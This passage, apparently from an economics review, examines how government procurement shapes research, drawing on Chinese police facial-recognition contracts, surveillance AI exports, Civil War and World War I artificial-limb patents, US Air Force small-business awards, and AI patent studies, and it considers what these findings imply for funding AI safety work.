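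To separate these effects, the researchers looked at software for storing, moving and managing data. Firms with data-rich contracts released more of it, so they seemed to be improving their general tools. But when the researchers controlled for how much of this software each firm had made before its contract, the estimated commercial gain barely changed. They concluded that a good part of the gain came directly from reusing the data or the algorithms trained on it.

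This evidence is indirect, since Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman did not observe any firm moving a police algorithm into a product for shops. In *Discussion of Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021)*, the economist Matilde Bombardini (2021) responded to an earlier draft in which commercial and government software both rose by about one product, with no delay for commercial software. She pointed out that this implied complete and immediate sharing between the two uses. She suggested checking whether the gain was smaller for firms that already had plenty of data, or for firms whose other products were medical, where street video should help less. The published paper does not compare these groups of firms. Its estimates are easier to believe than the draft's, because government software rises by more than commercial software.

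Bombardini also asked whether the government restricted what suppliers could do with the data. Beraja and colleagues accept that legal or technical limits may exist, but argue that a firm can still benefit if it keeps the trained algorithm. That seems right, so a buyer who wants to prevent this benefit would have to restrict the algorithm as well as the data.

She also found that more firms compete for contracts with police forces that have more data, and that their bids are lower. This suggests that suppliers treat the data as part of their payment, so the contract price understates how much the state is offering.

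### Did the police simply pick better firms?

Firms that won data-rich contracts were stronger to begin with. On average, they were founded in 2007 or 2008, had $35.3 million in capital and had already released 27 products. Firms that won data-scarce contracts were founded in 2010 on average, had $19.9 million in capital and had released 21 products.

The statistical model removes any constant advantage, but a stronger firm might also grow faster. Beraja and colleagues found no significant difference in commercial output between the two groups before their contracts, after allowing for fixed differences between firms. They also built an index from each firm's age, capital, rounds of investment and past output, and let its effect vary over time. The estimates hardly changed, and the effect was about the same size among firms above and below the median on the index.

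Bombardini suggested that prefectures with many cameras may be better at spotting firms with growth potential. The same checks only partly address this harder objection, because a police force might notice a talented team or a promising prototype before either shows up in the firm's output or finances. The comparison of output before the contract is also fairly imprecise, with standard errors of about half a product, so it could miss a modest difference in growth.

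As a further check, the researchers reclassified every public security contract as data-rich and every contract from other public bodies, such as banks and schools, as data-scarce, and found similar results. This shows that the result holds under a very different measure of data. They argue that it also counts against selection because stronger firms, such as those with more capital, are often on the opposite side of the new comparison. However, their own table of averages shows better-capitalised firms on the data-rich side in both comparisons, which weakens that argument.

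### Other benefits of a data-rich contract

Prefectures with many cameras may also be richer, sign larger contracts or ask for different work. The researchers combined local income per head, the contract's value and the tasks listed in its text into a second index, and the estimate again changed little. This also partly addresses Bombardini's concern that data-rich contracts might require more separate pieces of software.

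A prestigious contract could attract investors and customers even if the data were useless. To test this, the researchers looked at subsidiaries whose parent company had already won a government contract through another subsidiary, since a further win should reveal little new about the company's quality. The effect remained, as it did when they separately excluded Beijing and Shanghai, where political connections may be worth most, and contracts from a firm's home province.

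These checks make it unlikely that any one of the other benefits explains the whole result. They are weaker evidence of how much of the result is due to data alone, because an index built from a few measurable features can miss benefits such as advice from police engineers or a promise of later work.

### Weak points in the measurements

Bombardini was puzzled by the use of cameras per person to measure how much data a city has. Suppose Harbin, with 10.6 million people, has 100,000 cameras and Daqing, with 2.9 million, has 50,000. Daqing counts as richer in data, with about 17 cameras per thousand people against Harbin's 9, although Harbin's cameras probably record far more faces. She would have multiplied cameras by population, perhaps adjusting for land area. Beraja and colleagues answered that repeated views of the same person matter for training. They also tried the total number of cameras,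 which would put Harbin ahead, and got much the same result.

The neural network was less accurate at sorting software by customer than by function, matching the human labels 72 per cent of the time rather than 98 per cent. If it misclassified some police software as commercial, the apparent gain in software for private customers could be overstated. The researchers respond that the network classified government software very accurately and put many unclear products in the general category rather than the commercial one. The results did not change when they raised the network's confidence threshold from 50 per cent to 60 or 70 per cent.

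Even if the network had wrongly classified a fifth of the extra government products as commercial, that would explain only about 0.7 of the 1.9. The classification also doesn't affect the second study's main result, that contracts raise total output.

### When the police buy because of unrest

The second study, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), examines why local governments buy facial recognition. It uses a database of news reports to identify 9,267 protests, public demands and political threats in China between 2014 and 2020. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, its public security AI contracts rose by 0.20 standard deviations the following quarter.

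Some other local change, such as an economic slump, might have caused both the unrest and the buying. The researchers therefore used weather as an instrument, because bad weather can keep people off the streets but should not otherwise affect whether police buy software a few months later. They started with 18 weather measures and used LASSO, a statistical method, to select the combinations that best predicted unrest. They allowed weather to have a larger effect on days with unrest elsewhere in China, since it makes little difference when no protest is planned.

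With the instrument, the effect was between 0.35 and 0.38. These estimates depend partly on how the procedure randomly divided the data, and the median over 100 divisions was 0.24. Weather alone did not predict purchases, so the method depends on combining it with unrest elsewhere, which is less obviously random than weather. Unrest leads to purchases in each version of the analysis, but the size of the effect is less clear.

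The purchases also seem to reduce unrest. Weather that usually brings unrest had about a quarter less effect in prefectures whose past stock of public security AI was one standard deviation higher. AI bought by other public bodies had no significant effect like this. A government that finds such software useful against protest has a reason to keep buying it. If directed technical change estimates from other fields also hold for AI, a lasting shift in research would require that continued buying.

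### What happened to the suppliers

The researchers then followed firms whose first government contract came from a public security agency in a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Two years later, these firms had released about 10 more products than they otherwise would have, a rise of 48.6 per cent. About 5 of the 10 were commercial and 3.5 were for governments. When the researchers used weather to predict the unrest, the estimated increase was 9.3 products.

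Winning a contract in a tense place might be a sign of good political connections. To allow for this, the study compared firms that won public security contracts with firms that won contracts in equally tense places from bodies such as public banks, hospitals and schools. The public security contracts brought 9.8 more products than the others. The result is much weaker after controlling for the size of the firm and the contract, which reduces the difference to 4.0 with a standard error of 3.8. With unrest predicted from weather, the difference is 4.1 with a standard error of 1.7, so some effect probably remains.

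Beraja and colleagues respond that controlling for a contract's value removes one of the ways the contract affects firms. This is a good reason to omit the control when asking whether state demand affects firms, because the effect of a bigger contract should count. The smaller estimate, which includes the control, is better for judging whether police data matters.

The evidence on exports is more limited. Firms with these public security contracts were 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms with contracts from other public bodies, which the researchers describe as a tripling. But they found only 176 export deals across all 7,837 firms, and 1 per cent of the contract winners had ever exported. The estimated effect can exceed that rate because the calculation gives more weight to firms with many subsidiaries, so a few large companies may account for much of the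 effect.

### Firms without contracts

The winners could have gained at the expense of other firms, by hiring away their engineers or taking their customers. The first study mentions the related risk that giving data to selected firms discourages new ones from entering. *AI-tocracy* tests for losses in three groups of firms that never won a contract.

| Firms without contracts | Change in all software after two years | Change in commercial software |
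|---|---|---|
| Based where unrest occurred | +24.0 | +9.8 |
| Based in the same prefecture as a contract winner | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Owned by the same parent as a contract winner | −0.5 | +1.4 |

None of the groups shows a statistically detectable loss. The first row's gain of 24 products is hard to attribute to other firms' contracts, because it is more than twice what the winners themselves gained. Something else in those places probably raised output, and the researchers acknowledge that local policy may change after unrest. The second row is more informative because its estimates are precise, and they show little change among firms near a winner.

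In the third row, commercial software rose while total software did not. Government software barely changed, which implies that these firms released about 1.8 fewer general products. General software includes underlying methods, such as a technique for synchronising several cameras, so the drop might mean that sister companies shifted from general work to saleable products. It might also be noise or a change in how firms describe their software. The researchers do not test the drop separately.

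Public security contracts that followed unrest raised suppliers' commercial output at least as much as those that followed quiet periods. This suggests that politically motivated buying did not narrow what suppliers made.

### Selling the same technology abroad

Bombardini asked whether government demand had made China specialise in face recognition over other kinds of AI. A follow-up paper by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, partly answers this question. They collected 1,636 international deals in surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, mainly from company announcements and news reports. China exported the most, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

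Large exporters tend to sell a lot of everything, so the researchers compared surveillance AI with other advanced goods, such as robotics and genomics products. Relative to those goods and to other exporters, China was 47.4 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a given country. The United States came second, more than 10 points behind. The comparison goods did not include other kinds of AI, so it is unclear whether facial recognition grew at the expense of fields such as language or medical AI.

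Relative to its trade in other advanced goods, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies. American exports did not show this pattern. Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years of unrest, by 7 to 10 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in unrest, but they did not buy more from the United States in those years.

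Economists call it a home-market effect when large domestic demand turns a country into an exporter. Beraja and colleagues think this happened with facial recognition, and that police demand in China helped firms develop products that foreign governments then wanted for similar reasons. If so, a state's orders also influence research through exports, because foreign orders for the same features give firms a reason to keep working on them.

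The data cannot establish this, because Chinese AI firms also receive subsidies, and the government may support some exports for diplomatic reasons. American companies may also have left the market to China. Of the 23 American firms in the data, IBM, Microsoft and Google had announced limits on such sales, the first in 2018. But China already favoured autocracies and weak democracies before 2018, so the American limits were probably not the main cause.

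### From more software to less safety

The two contract studies give good evidence that state demand affects AI development. The first has the cleaner comparison because both groups in it are police contracts, and the second shows that an event outside the industry can trigger the demand. They provide more evidence about the rate of development than about its direction, though *AI-tocracy* also reports that suppliers released more government software with surveillance functions.

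Neither study measures safety. A registered product counts the same regardless of how often it misidentifies people, whether a printed mask can fool it, and whether anyone can explain its matches. *AI-tocracy* describes most of the products as small inventions rather than major advances. Some new versions may well have been more robust, but others may have been the same program adapted for a new customer. The US government's accuracy tests for face recognition would fill only part of this gap.

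If police contracts did not crowd out commercial software, that gives some reason to think they did not crowd out safety work either. A large order could tie up a firm's limited supply of engineers, but these firms managed to serve both kinds of customer. Police contracts also bring data that can make up for lost engineering time. Contracts from banks, hospitals and schools bring much less, so they give a clearer view of the effect of losing engineers. *AI-tocracy* reports that the change in commercial output after such contracts ranged from a fall of 0.4 products to a rise of 1.9, depending on the method. The loss of engineers to contract work was therefore probably modest, although the range of error on the lowest estimate includes a fall of two products.

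But police data helped commercial software more than it would probably help much safety work. In the formula for the firm, more police data raises commercial output directly through F_G, which can offset a loss of engineers in the last term. If C stands for safety work instead, F_G is probably smaller, since extra face images improve accuracy more than they improve explanations or defences against attack. The same contract could then raise commercial output and reduce safety work, even if it took the same number of engineers from each.

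Managers also have less reason to replace a safety researcher than an engineer whose products bring in revenue. Even if a firm's safety work stayed the same while its output rose by 48.6 per cent, safety work per product would fall by about a third.

The test for firms without contracts cannot show effects outside face recognition, because all of those firms also make face recognition software. Beraja and colleagues say in a footnote to *AI-tocracy* that they cannot tell whether growth in face recognition harmed other kinds of AI or fields outside AI. A researcher who left a university robustness group to join a police supplier would appear in their data only as part of the supplier's higher output.

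The same records could support a more direct test. The neural network sorted products by function with 98 per cent accuracy, so researchers could add a category for software that detects masks and doctored photographs, or that records the reasons for a match. They could then see whether this category grows more slowly after a data-rich contract. The test would work better for robustness than for interpretability, because a firm can sell a mask detector as a separate product, while a study of how a matcher works internally is more likely to be published as a paper or kept inside the firm than registered as software.

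## Evidence from defence and medical procurement

The Chinese studies show that police contracts lead to more software, but not which qualities the engineers worked on. Inventors of artificial limbs, by contrast, described in their patents what they were trying to improve, and the US government paid for these limbs in two wars under very different rules. Clemens and Rogers (2023), in *Demand Shocks, Procurement Policies, and the Nature of Medical Innovation*, used those patents to test whether the way a government buys affects the problems inventors choose.

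### Two wars and two kinds of buyer

Around 35,000 Union soldiers survived the American Civil War with an amputation. The Union government paid fixed prices for their artificial limbs, $75 for a leg and $50 for an arm. A board of physicians examined each maker's prototype, and soldiers could pick any maker whose limb the board considered "serviceable". With few exceptions, makers could not charge soldiers extra. One leading manufacturer told the government that a leg cost him $150 to make, so some makers could earn a profit only by finding cheaper ways to produce limbs.

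World War I left an estimated 300,000 amputees worldwide. Only 4,000 were American, but US firms played a large part in supplying artificial limbs to the rest. By then army doctors, rather than soldiers, largely decided which limbs to use. American amputees could hardly leave the army without spending months in rehabilitation and wearing a standard-issue limb every day. Officials cared far more about getting veterans back to work than about their comfort. Some doctors had patients pound their stumps on a hard surface to toughen them.

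Clemens and Rogers do not know the exact payment terms for artificial limbs in World War I, but the most common contracts at the time were "cost-plus", in which the government covers the supplier's costs and adds a fee. A supplier on those terms has little reason to cut costs.

### Reading traits from patents

The researchers read about 1,200 patents from the two periods, about 500 for artificial limbs and the rest for other medical and mechanical devices. They recorded which traits each inventor emphasised. They classed cost, simplicity and adjustability as production traits (a factory can make an adjustable limb to a standard pattern and fit it to the wearer later). The quality traits were comfort, appearance and "appliances", meaning interchangeable attachments for jobs such as hammering or welding. The remaining traits were durability and materials.

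To cover more patents, they listed keywords for each trait, added words that occur in similar contexts, and trained a model on these words and the text around them. The model then coded about 746,000 patents, 814 of them for prosthetic devices. For each trait, they calculated

change = (wartime share − pre-war share)ₗᵢₘᵦₛ − (wartime share − pre-war share)ₒₜₕₑᵣₛ

where a share is the proportion of patents that emphasise the trait. The "others" are a weighted mix of patent classes that resembled limb patents before the war. A simpler version leaves out the second bracket. The table gives both, in percentage points.

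| Trait | US, Civil War: simple | US, Civil War: against other patents | US, World War I: simple | US, World War I: against other patents | Britain, World War I: simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | +15.2 | +14.1 | +7.9 | +5.0 | +2.8 |
| Simplicity | +23.8 | +19.5 | +4.3 | −0.1 | +22.6 |
| Adjustability | +17.1 | +7.6 | +9.9 | +11.6 | +11.8 |
| Average of these three | +18.7 | +19.0 | +7.4 | +3.8 | +12.4 |
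| Comfort | +15.0 | +30.3 | −11.9 | −11.6 | −23.0 |
| Work attachments | +4.9 | – | +6.5 | +3.8 | +11.2 |
| Appearance | −18.2 | +7.8 | +3.3 | +6.8 | −20.9 |

The average for the three production traits more than doubled during the Civil War, from 16 per cent beforehand. The price per limb also fell. Industry figures imply that makers' revenue per limb dropped from about $150 in 1859 to about $65 in 1865.

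Comfort improved when soldiers chose their own artificial limbs, as in the Civil War, and declined when doctors chose for them. The Civil War result makes sense because makers who could not compete on price had to attract soldiers in some other way, and soldiers could soon tell whether a leg hurt. The three legs that experts rated highest accounted for just under 60 per cent of sales.

### How much the buyer explains

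A comparison of artificial arms and legs during the Civil War supports the idea that low prices led inventors to work on production. Government payments covered about two-thirds of the pre-war cost of an artificial arm and three-quarters of the cost of a leg, and inventors of artificial arms shifted further towards cutting costs. The industry was already established and was not about to turn to production anyway, since the leading manufacturer's patents went back to 1846 and interest in production had changed only gradually during the 1850s.

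The comparison between the wars is weaker, since they were fifty years apart and differed in many ways besides procurement. The British figures also fit the explanation less well than the American ones. British inventors' emphasis on simplicity rose almost as much in World War I as Americans' had in the Civil War, though their interest in cost barely rose. Clemens and Rogers coded the British patents by keyword search and had no comparison group for them, so the estimated rise in simplicity may be wrong. But it could also mean that very large orders push makers towards simpler production whatever the payment terms.

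The evidence on quality is uneven. In their 2020 abstract, Clemens and Rogers cited appearance as an example of a trait that followed buyers' preferences. By 2023 they considered that evidence weak, and the Civil War estimate changes sign depending on the method. They added work attachments only after a referee suggested it, and the American increase is marginally statistically significant. The results for comfort held up under every method they tried.

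The safest conclusion is that production gets cheaper when a buyer pays a low fixed price for a product that passes a basic test. The product's other qualities seem to depend on the preferences of whoever chooses it, and in World War I the people who wore artificial limbs did not choose them.

Even so, the 12-point fall was in the share of patents that emphasised comfort, and their number may not have fallen. Limb patents roughly doubled during World War I relative to patents in other fields. If the total doubled, the number emphasising comfort fell only if their share had started below about 24 per cent. Inventors may have done as much work on comfort as before while doing far more on everything else.

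The boom in limb patents did not last either. Inventors obtained 87 in the five years around 1865 but only 27 in the five years around 1869. When the government later offered Union veterans cash or a replacement limb, the overwhelming majority took the cash, which suggests the limbs were still not very good. The drop in patents is consistent with Acemoglu's estimates for other fields, in which the effect of a temporary push on research eventually fades.

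### How strongly research follows the market

The Civil War data also give a number for the market-size effect. Limb makers sold about $53,000 worth of limbs in 1859, and the Union programme added an average of $91,000 a year, so revenue rose to about 2.7 times its earlier level. Patenting rose to about 3.4 times what the trend in other fields would predict. The elasticity of patenting with respect to revenue, roughly the percentage rise in patents for each 1 per cent rise in revenue, is therefore

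ln(3.4) / ln(2.7) ≈ 1.2

The number of makers rose from 5 to at least 17, which gives a similar elasticity. Clemens and Rogers note that both elasticities are higher than typical long-run estimates for medical research, and suggest that inventors respond faster in a crisis.

Much of the other evidence comes from research on drugs. In a summary of their work, Clemens and Rogers list a 2004 paper by Acemoglu and Joshua Linn among the studies linking market size to the flow of new drugs. The US Congressional Budget Office drew on these studies when it estimated that lower drug prices would at least moderately reduce future drug development.

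A larger market does not necessarily move research into neglected areas. *Pharmaceutical Profits and the Social Value of Innovation* finds that after Medicare Part D began helping older Americans pay for prescription drugs, companies developed more biotechnology products for illnesses of old age, but mostly for diseases that already had several treatments. Products for rare diseases did not increase. If AI companies respond similarly, extra government revenue with no conditions attached would mostly pay for more of what they already do.

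### Open and specified research contracts

A government that pays for research has to decide how precisely to describe what it wants. The US Air Force has used two approaches in its Small Business Innovation Research programme, which funds small firms to develop new technology. "Conventional" topics named a specific need, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. Alongside these, from 2018, "Open" topics invited firms to propose anything they thought the Air Force might use.

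Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, compared the two using 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the programme. Three evaluators scored each proposal on its technology, team and commercial potential, and the highest-scoring proposals won until the money ran out. Firms just above and just below the cut-off should be much alike, so a later difference between them is probably an effect of the award. In simplified form, the researchers estimated

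Yᵢ = β₁Aᵢ + β₂(Aᵢ × Oᵢ) + controls + εᵢ

Yᵢ is 1 if firm *i* later achieved a given outcome, Aᵢ is 1 if it won an award, and Oᵢ is 1 if the topic was Open. The controls include the firm's rank and the topic. The effect of a Conventional award is β₁, and the effect of an Open award is β₁ + β₂. For later defence contracts outside the programme, β₁ was −8.6 percentage points and β₂ was 20.0, so an Open award raised the chance of such a contract by 11.4 points.

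| Later outcome | Effect of an Open award | Effect of a Conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contract outside the programme | +11.4 points | −8.6 points, not significant |
| Venture capital | About +12 points | None detected |
| Any patent | +8.9 points | Negative, weakly significant |
| Patent drawing on an unusually wide range of fields | +7.0 points | None detected |
| More than one further small-business award | None detected | About three times the average rate, weakly significant |

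The Open awards did better, although they were smaller, at about $50,000 compared with $150,000 for the others. The margins of error are wide, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

Open topics attracted younger firms and more from places such as Silicon Valley, so the type of firm might explain the difference. But the results barely changed when Howell and colleagues controlled for each firm's age, size and technology. They also found that, among 507 firms that had applied to a Conventional topic before applying to an Open one, an Open award raised the chance of a later defence contract by 15.1 percentage points.

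The check that is most useful for other settings used only Conventional topics. The researchers measured how much the proposals for each topic differed, and treated topics with more varied proposals as less specific. Winners on less specific topics later produced more patents than winners on narrow topics, and their patents were more original and more heavily cited. Winning on narrow topics reduced patenting.

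Policymakers had long worried about "SBIR mills", firms that live on one small award after another without selling much to the military or anyone else. The last row of the table suggests that specified contracts help create them. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on contracts and patents, because the estimate is only weakly significant and shrinks in a larger sample. Nearly all the Open applicants in 2020 were new to the programme, but it had opened only two years earlier, which gave few firms time to become regulars.

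The study counts commercial success and patents without sorting them by purpose. Anduril, which makes software and hardware for military use, won its first US government contract through an Open award in 2019, and by the end of 2023 it had at least $756 million in contracts from the armed services. An open call lets firms propose what they think will sell, and commercial potential was part of the score. If private customers do not pay for interpretability, such a call probably won't produce much of it.

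A government can choose a subject without dictating the solution. Howell and colleagues point to the US Department of Energy, whose topics are broader than the Air Force's Conventional ones. Earlier research found that the department's awards had strong positive effects. One of its 2022 topics covered solar hardware and software, with affordability and reliability among the aims.

A demanding specification can also lead engineers to work on a quality they would otherwise neglect. Price (2015), in *Procuring Innovation*, recounts that in 1958 the start-up Fairchild Semiconductor had agreed to supply transistors for the Minuteman missile. The programme needed them to be hundreds of times more reliable than any then available, but Fairchild's kept failing at random. Tests showed that even a pencil tap could shake loose specks of metal and cause a short circuit. The missile programme had set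 a standard for the result, much as the Union's physicians did when they asked only for a serviceable limb. A narrow Air Force topic often specifies the device itself, which leaves the firm less room to find something better.

### The officials behind the contract

Whoever writes a specification has to know what to ask for. *Buyers' role in innovation procurement* (Decarolis, de Rassenfosse and colleagues, 2021) measures how much this matters by studying what happened when federal officials died. The study covers 1,750 US research contracts from 2006 to 2012, most of them for defence. Contractors must cite the contract number in any patent that results from the work, so the researchers could match patents to contracts.

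Researchers used age and salary to identify employees who were probably managers. When the share of these employees who died in the six months before a contract award rose by 1 per cent, patents per contract fell by 32.3 per cent and citations to those patents by 20.5 per cent. Deaths after the award had a much weaker effect, and deaths among other staff had none. The researchers conclude that experienced managers matter most while an office is defining its needs and choosing a contractor.

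The average contract produced only 0.13 patents, so a 32.3 per cent fall means about 4 fewer patents per 100 contracts. The average office had 930 of these senior employees, so if the 1 per cent is a percentage point, about nine of them would have to die within six months to produce the effect. The finding about timing is probably more useful than the exact size of the effect.

This could help explain why some specified contracts do badly. A narrow topic relies on an official's guess about which technology will work, while an open one leaves more of that judgement to the firms. An AI safety requirement would be hard to write well, since an official would need to understand both the agency's work and how a model can fail. Outside experts might help, and defence programmes often hire them when they lack technical staff.

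### Crowding in and crowding out

Studies of whole industries and regions mostly find that government demand raises private research. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2025), by Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, found that government funding increased firms' own later research spending, using data on industries in rich countries and on individual firms in France. Governments may favour industries that are already growing, so the researchers used predicted changes in defence research spending as an instrument. Defence budgets depend largely on military needs, so they are less likely to follow an industry's commercial prospects.

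Private research depends on what the government buys as well as how much it spends. In *Does the Technological Content of Government Demand Matter for Private R&D?*, Slavtchev and Wiederhold (2016) model a government that moves part of its existing budget from ordinary goods to high-tech ones. In the model, this shift raises the return on innovation across the economy, so firms do more research. Their data on changes in federal purchases within US states over time support this prediction.

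The Air Force results seem to conflict with this, because narrow awards reduced patenting and may have displaced other defence contracts. But Howell and colleagues compared firms that won with similar firms that lost, while Moretti and colleagues included spending by whole industries. A contract can narrow the winner's research while the prospect of later contracts encourages rivals to do more. Research spending can also rise without producing more patents.

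The type of contract probably matters too. Howell and colleagues cite Belenzon and Cioaca's finding that government research contracts increase private research because they carry an implicit promise of larger orders later. That promise is worth more if the firm can also sell the result elsewhere. The Chinese police suppliers could, and their commercial output rose. A firm that develops a coating for one type of aircraft has fewer other customers, and its best next step may be to apply for another award.

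On balance, the evidence suggests that government demand crowds in research overall, though narrow contracts are probably an exception. It shows much less about which kinds of research grow, because "high-tech" includes both missile guidance systems and tools for finding faults in them. None of these studies tracks the researchers who might otherwise have worked on something else.

### From limbs and aircraft to AI models

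The Civil War response was so strong partly because the government became the industry's main customer, accounting for about 63 per cent of its revenue if other sales held steady. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general AI models, has a very large private market. If a government provides 5 per cent of such a company's revenue and then doubles its orders, total revenue rises by 5 per cent. With an elasticity of about 1, meaning that research grows in proportion to revenue, research also rises by about 5 per cent. The artificial limb results probably apply better to a face recognition firm that sells mainly to the police.

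A government that is a small customer has little power to change a model that a company also sells to everyone else, which also limits what it could achieve by asking for safety. The company might prefer to meet the requirement with an extra layer, such as a filter on the model's answers or a log of its decisions. When World War I doctors wanted veterans back at work, limb makers similarly designed attachments that a wearer could swap for each job. An extra layer may be all that some agencies need, but it would not require the company to learn more about how the model works inside.

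General-purpose technology also benefits the buyer, because a company can spread the cost of an improvement over all its customers. When Howell and colleagues left out aerospace and defence firms, their estimate of the effect of open contracts on later defence contracts rose from 9.4 to 16.4 points. They knew the industry of only about half the firms, but the result suggests that open contracts work at least as well for technology with civilian uses. A government that wanted safety research would probably get more from it if the methods also helped private customers, as a better defence against jailbreaks might.

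Measurement is the biggest obstacle. Kyle notes in a review of drug innovation policy that the output and benefits of drug research are relatively easy to observe. A soldier could feel whether an artificial leg hurt, and Fairchild could count failed transistors. An AI system's weakness to attack and false explanations are much harder to notice in daily use. Economists call a contract incomplete when it cannot specify or verify every quality the buyer cares about. Under such a contract, a low fixed price could lead a supplier to save money on the checks that the buyer cannot see. A cost-plus contract would reduce that pressure but give the supplier no particular reason to do the checks.

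Measuring only part of a quality can also distort research. Clemens and Rogers note that US regulators have historically required makers of many cancer drugs to show that patients live longer. They warn that such standards may discourage work on reducing side effects, and that approval and payment systems can put too much weight on safety and other qualities that are easy to quantify. An AI contract that required a high score on a robustness test could similarly draw safety researchers towards the attacks in the test and away from interpretability.

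## Where state research money for AI has gone

Like artificial limb patents, AI patents and papers record what people were trying to improve, but few researchers have used them to study safety. Most of the patent evidence is about how state money affected AI as a whole, while counts of papers show how much of the field works on safety.

### Government patents and the path AI took

*The direction of technical change in AI and the trajectory effects* (Iori, Martinelli and Mina, 2021) studied 114,670 AI patents that the US patent office granted between 1976 and 2019. Federal agencies, departments and national laboratories owned 929 of them. Another 3,597 acknowledged federal funding, which contractors have had to disclose since 1980. The military had the largest share of both groups. The Navy, Army and Air Force owned 63 per cent of the government-owned patents, and the Department of Defense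 funded 46 per cent of those that acknowledged federal funding.

Economists usually measure a patent's influence by counting the later patents that cite it. Iori and colleagues thought this missed too much. In the 1980s, Bell Laboratories and IBM patented speech recognition systems based on hidden Markov models, a statistical method on which today's voice assistants build. Neither patent gathered 200 citations in thirty years. The researchers therefore scored each patent *p* by the number of citation chains that run through it from the oldest patents in the network to the newest:

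Tₚ = (chains leading into *p*) × (chains leading out of *p*)

Suppose one chain leads into each of two patents. Fifty later patents cite the first, but no patent cites those fifty, so its score is 50. Only five patents cite the second, but each of the five starts 100 chains, so its score is 500.

They then estimated

ln(Tₚ) = β₀ + β₁Gₚ + β₂(Gₚ × tₚ) + β₃tₚ + controls + εₚ

where Gₚ is 1 if the government funded or owned the patent, and tₚ is the patent's position, meaning the length of the longest citation chain leading to it. The controls include its technical field and the size of the inventors' team. Leaving out the β₂ term, government-backed patents scored 224 per cent higher than others, or about 3.2 times as high. Agencies' own patents had by far the larger effect.

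| Type of patent | Extra influence, estimated separately | Extra influence, with both types and university ownership in one model |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor's patent with federal funding | +165% | +57% |
| Patent owned by a federal body | +868% | +634% |

The advantage was largest near the start of the network. For agency patents, it was 4.32 − 0.23t on the logarithmic scale, where t is the number of steps along the network, so it would vanish after about 19 steps. Iori and colleagues attribute the decline to private incentives taking over. The list of leading patent owners gives this some support, since Microsoft joined IBM at the top around 2000, and Google, Amazon and Apple became more important in the 2010s. But private companies had led the field from the start, and the model includes no measure of private spending, so their explanation is an interpretation. The advantage might also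 have declined because agencies turned to more specialised work, or to work they kept secret.

A government may simply back the most promising fields. To allow for this, the researchers paired each government-backed patent with another from the same technical class and a similar position, and the effect grew. They also used the number of defence patents in each class as an instrument, much as Moretti and colleagues did with defence research spending. That result is hard to believe because, taken literally, it means government funding multiplies a patent's score by more than 10¹⁷. Defence research is probably also related to influence through something other than government funding.

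The conclusion also depends on the measure, since government backing generally had a negative effect by ordinary citation counts. Iori and colleagues take this as proof that such counts miss long-run influence, and the hidden Markov model patents support their view. But a sceptic could equally argue that the chain score rewards patents for being in a densely connected part of the network.

The densest part of that network runs from early word recognition to Siri and Amazon Echo. These are advances in capability, and the study did not look for a branch of safety research. The study does suggest that state money matters most when a field is young. If the same is true of safety research, funding a new line of it early would do more than spending the same sum later.

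### National strategies and riskier inventions

Governments have since moved from backing single projects to publishing whole AI strategies. In the working paper *Innovation Policies and Inventors' Productivity*, Liu, Moshirian and colleagues examined how inventors in 42 countries responded to these strategies. They call the strategies "mission-oriented" because most direct public money to risky projects that companies would avoid. China's 2017 plan, for example, calls for exploratory research on questions where experts disagree.

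The researchers collected about 1.57 million AI patent filings from 2006 to 2019. They compared each inventor's filings before and after their country's first national AI policy with filings by inventors in countries that had no such policy yet. To measure novelty, they used a language model's summary of each patent's meaning to count how many filings from the same year closely resembled it, and they classed a patent as novel if there were none.

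| Outcome after a national AI policy | Change relative to countries without one |
|---|---|
| Share of an inventor's patents that are novel | +2.8 percentage points |
| Number of novel patents | +3.4% |
| Total patents | −9% |
| Average citations per patent | −30% |
| Patents weighted by citations | −37.5% |

Output rose everywhere, but more slowly in countries with a policy. The benefits may also take years to appear. Eight years after a policy, inventors were producing more of the top 1 per cent of patents than the comparison group, although they still produced fewer patents overall. Novel patents were about 30 per cent more likely than others to receive no citations, and 12 per cent more likely to be among the most cited tenth.

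Here a state changed what inventors attempted as well as how much they did, so this is better evidence about the direction of research than the Chinese contract studies. The estimates are less secure than they look because whole countries adopt these policies, which leaves few independent cases. When the researchers assigned policy dates at random, about 3 per cent of the trials produced a comparable fall in output. The draft also gives two different figures for the number of policies, 120 and 188.

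All of the policies promote AI, and some include rules or guidance on ethics and data. Several European countries relied more on such guidance, and both novelty and output fell there. Liu and colleagues suggest that the guidance may have made inventors less free to experiment. If so, that would be a drawback of asking for trustworthy AI in this way, but the comparison covers only a few countries, which differ in many other respects. The study also can't show whether the guidance led to safer inventions, because its eight patent categories, which range from speech to hardware, don't include safety.

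*AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) has the same gap. It uses a trained language model to sort patents into seven technical subfields, none of which is safety. Large private companies own most AI patents in the United States, while state-owned firms and universities play a large role in China. Yet patents in both countries concentrate on planning, vision and hardware. If a larger state role strongly changed the direction of research, one might expect the two countries' mixes to differ more. They could still differ within a subfield, since "vision" includes both monitoring crowds and detecting doctored photographs.

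### From vision papers to surveillance patents

The path from AI research to state use is easiest to follow in computer vision. *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) traced papers from a leading vision conference to the patents that later drew on them. The study covered more than 19,000 papers and 23,000 patents, and most of the applications concerned detecting people, according to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*. The researchers also read a random sample of 100 papers and 100 patents closely, and Nature Asia reports that 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents extracted data about people. Papers often described those people as "objects", which made the surveillance use harder to see.

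Irish Tech News reports that the number of computer vision papers linked to surveillance patents rose fivefold over the decades studied. Jathan Sadowski, who wrote the accompanying commentary in *Nature*, agreed that the study shows close ties between academic research and surveillance by armies, police forces and companies.

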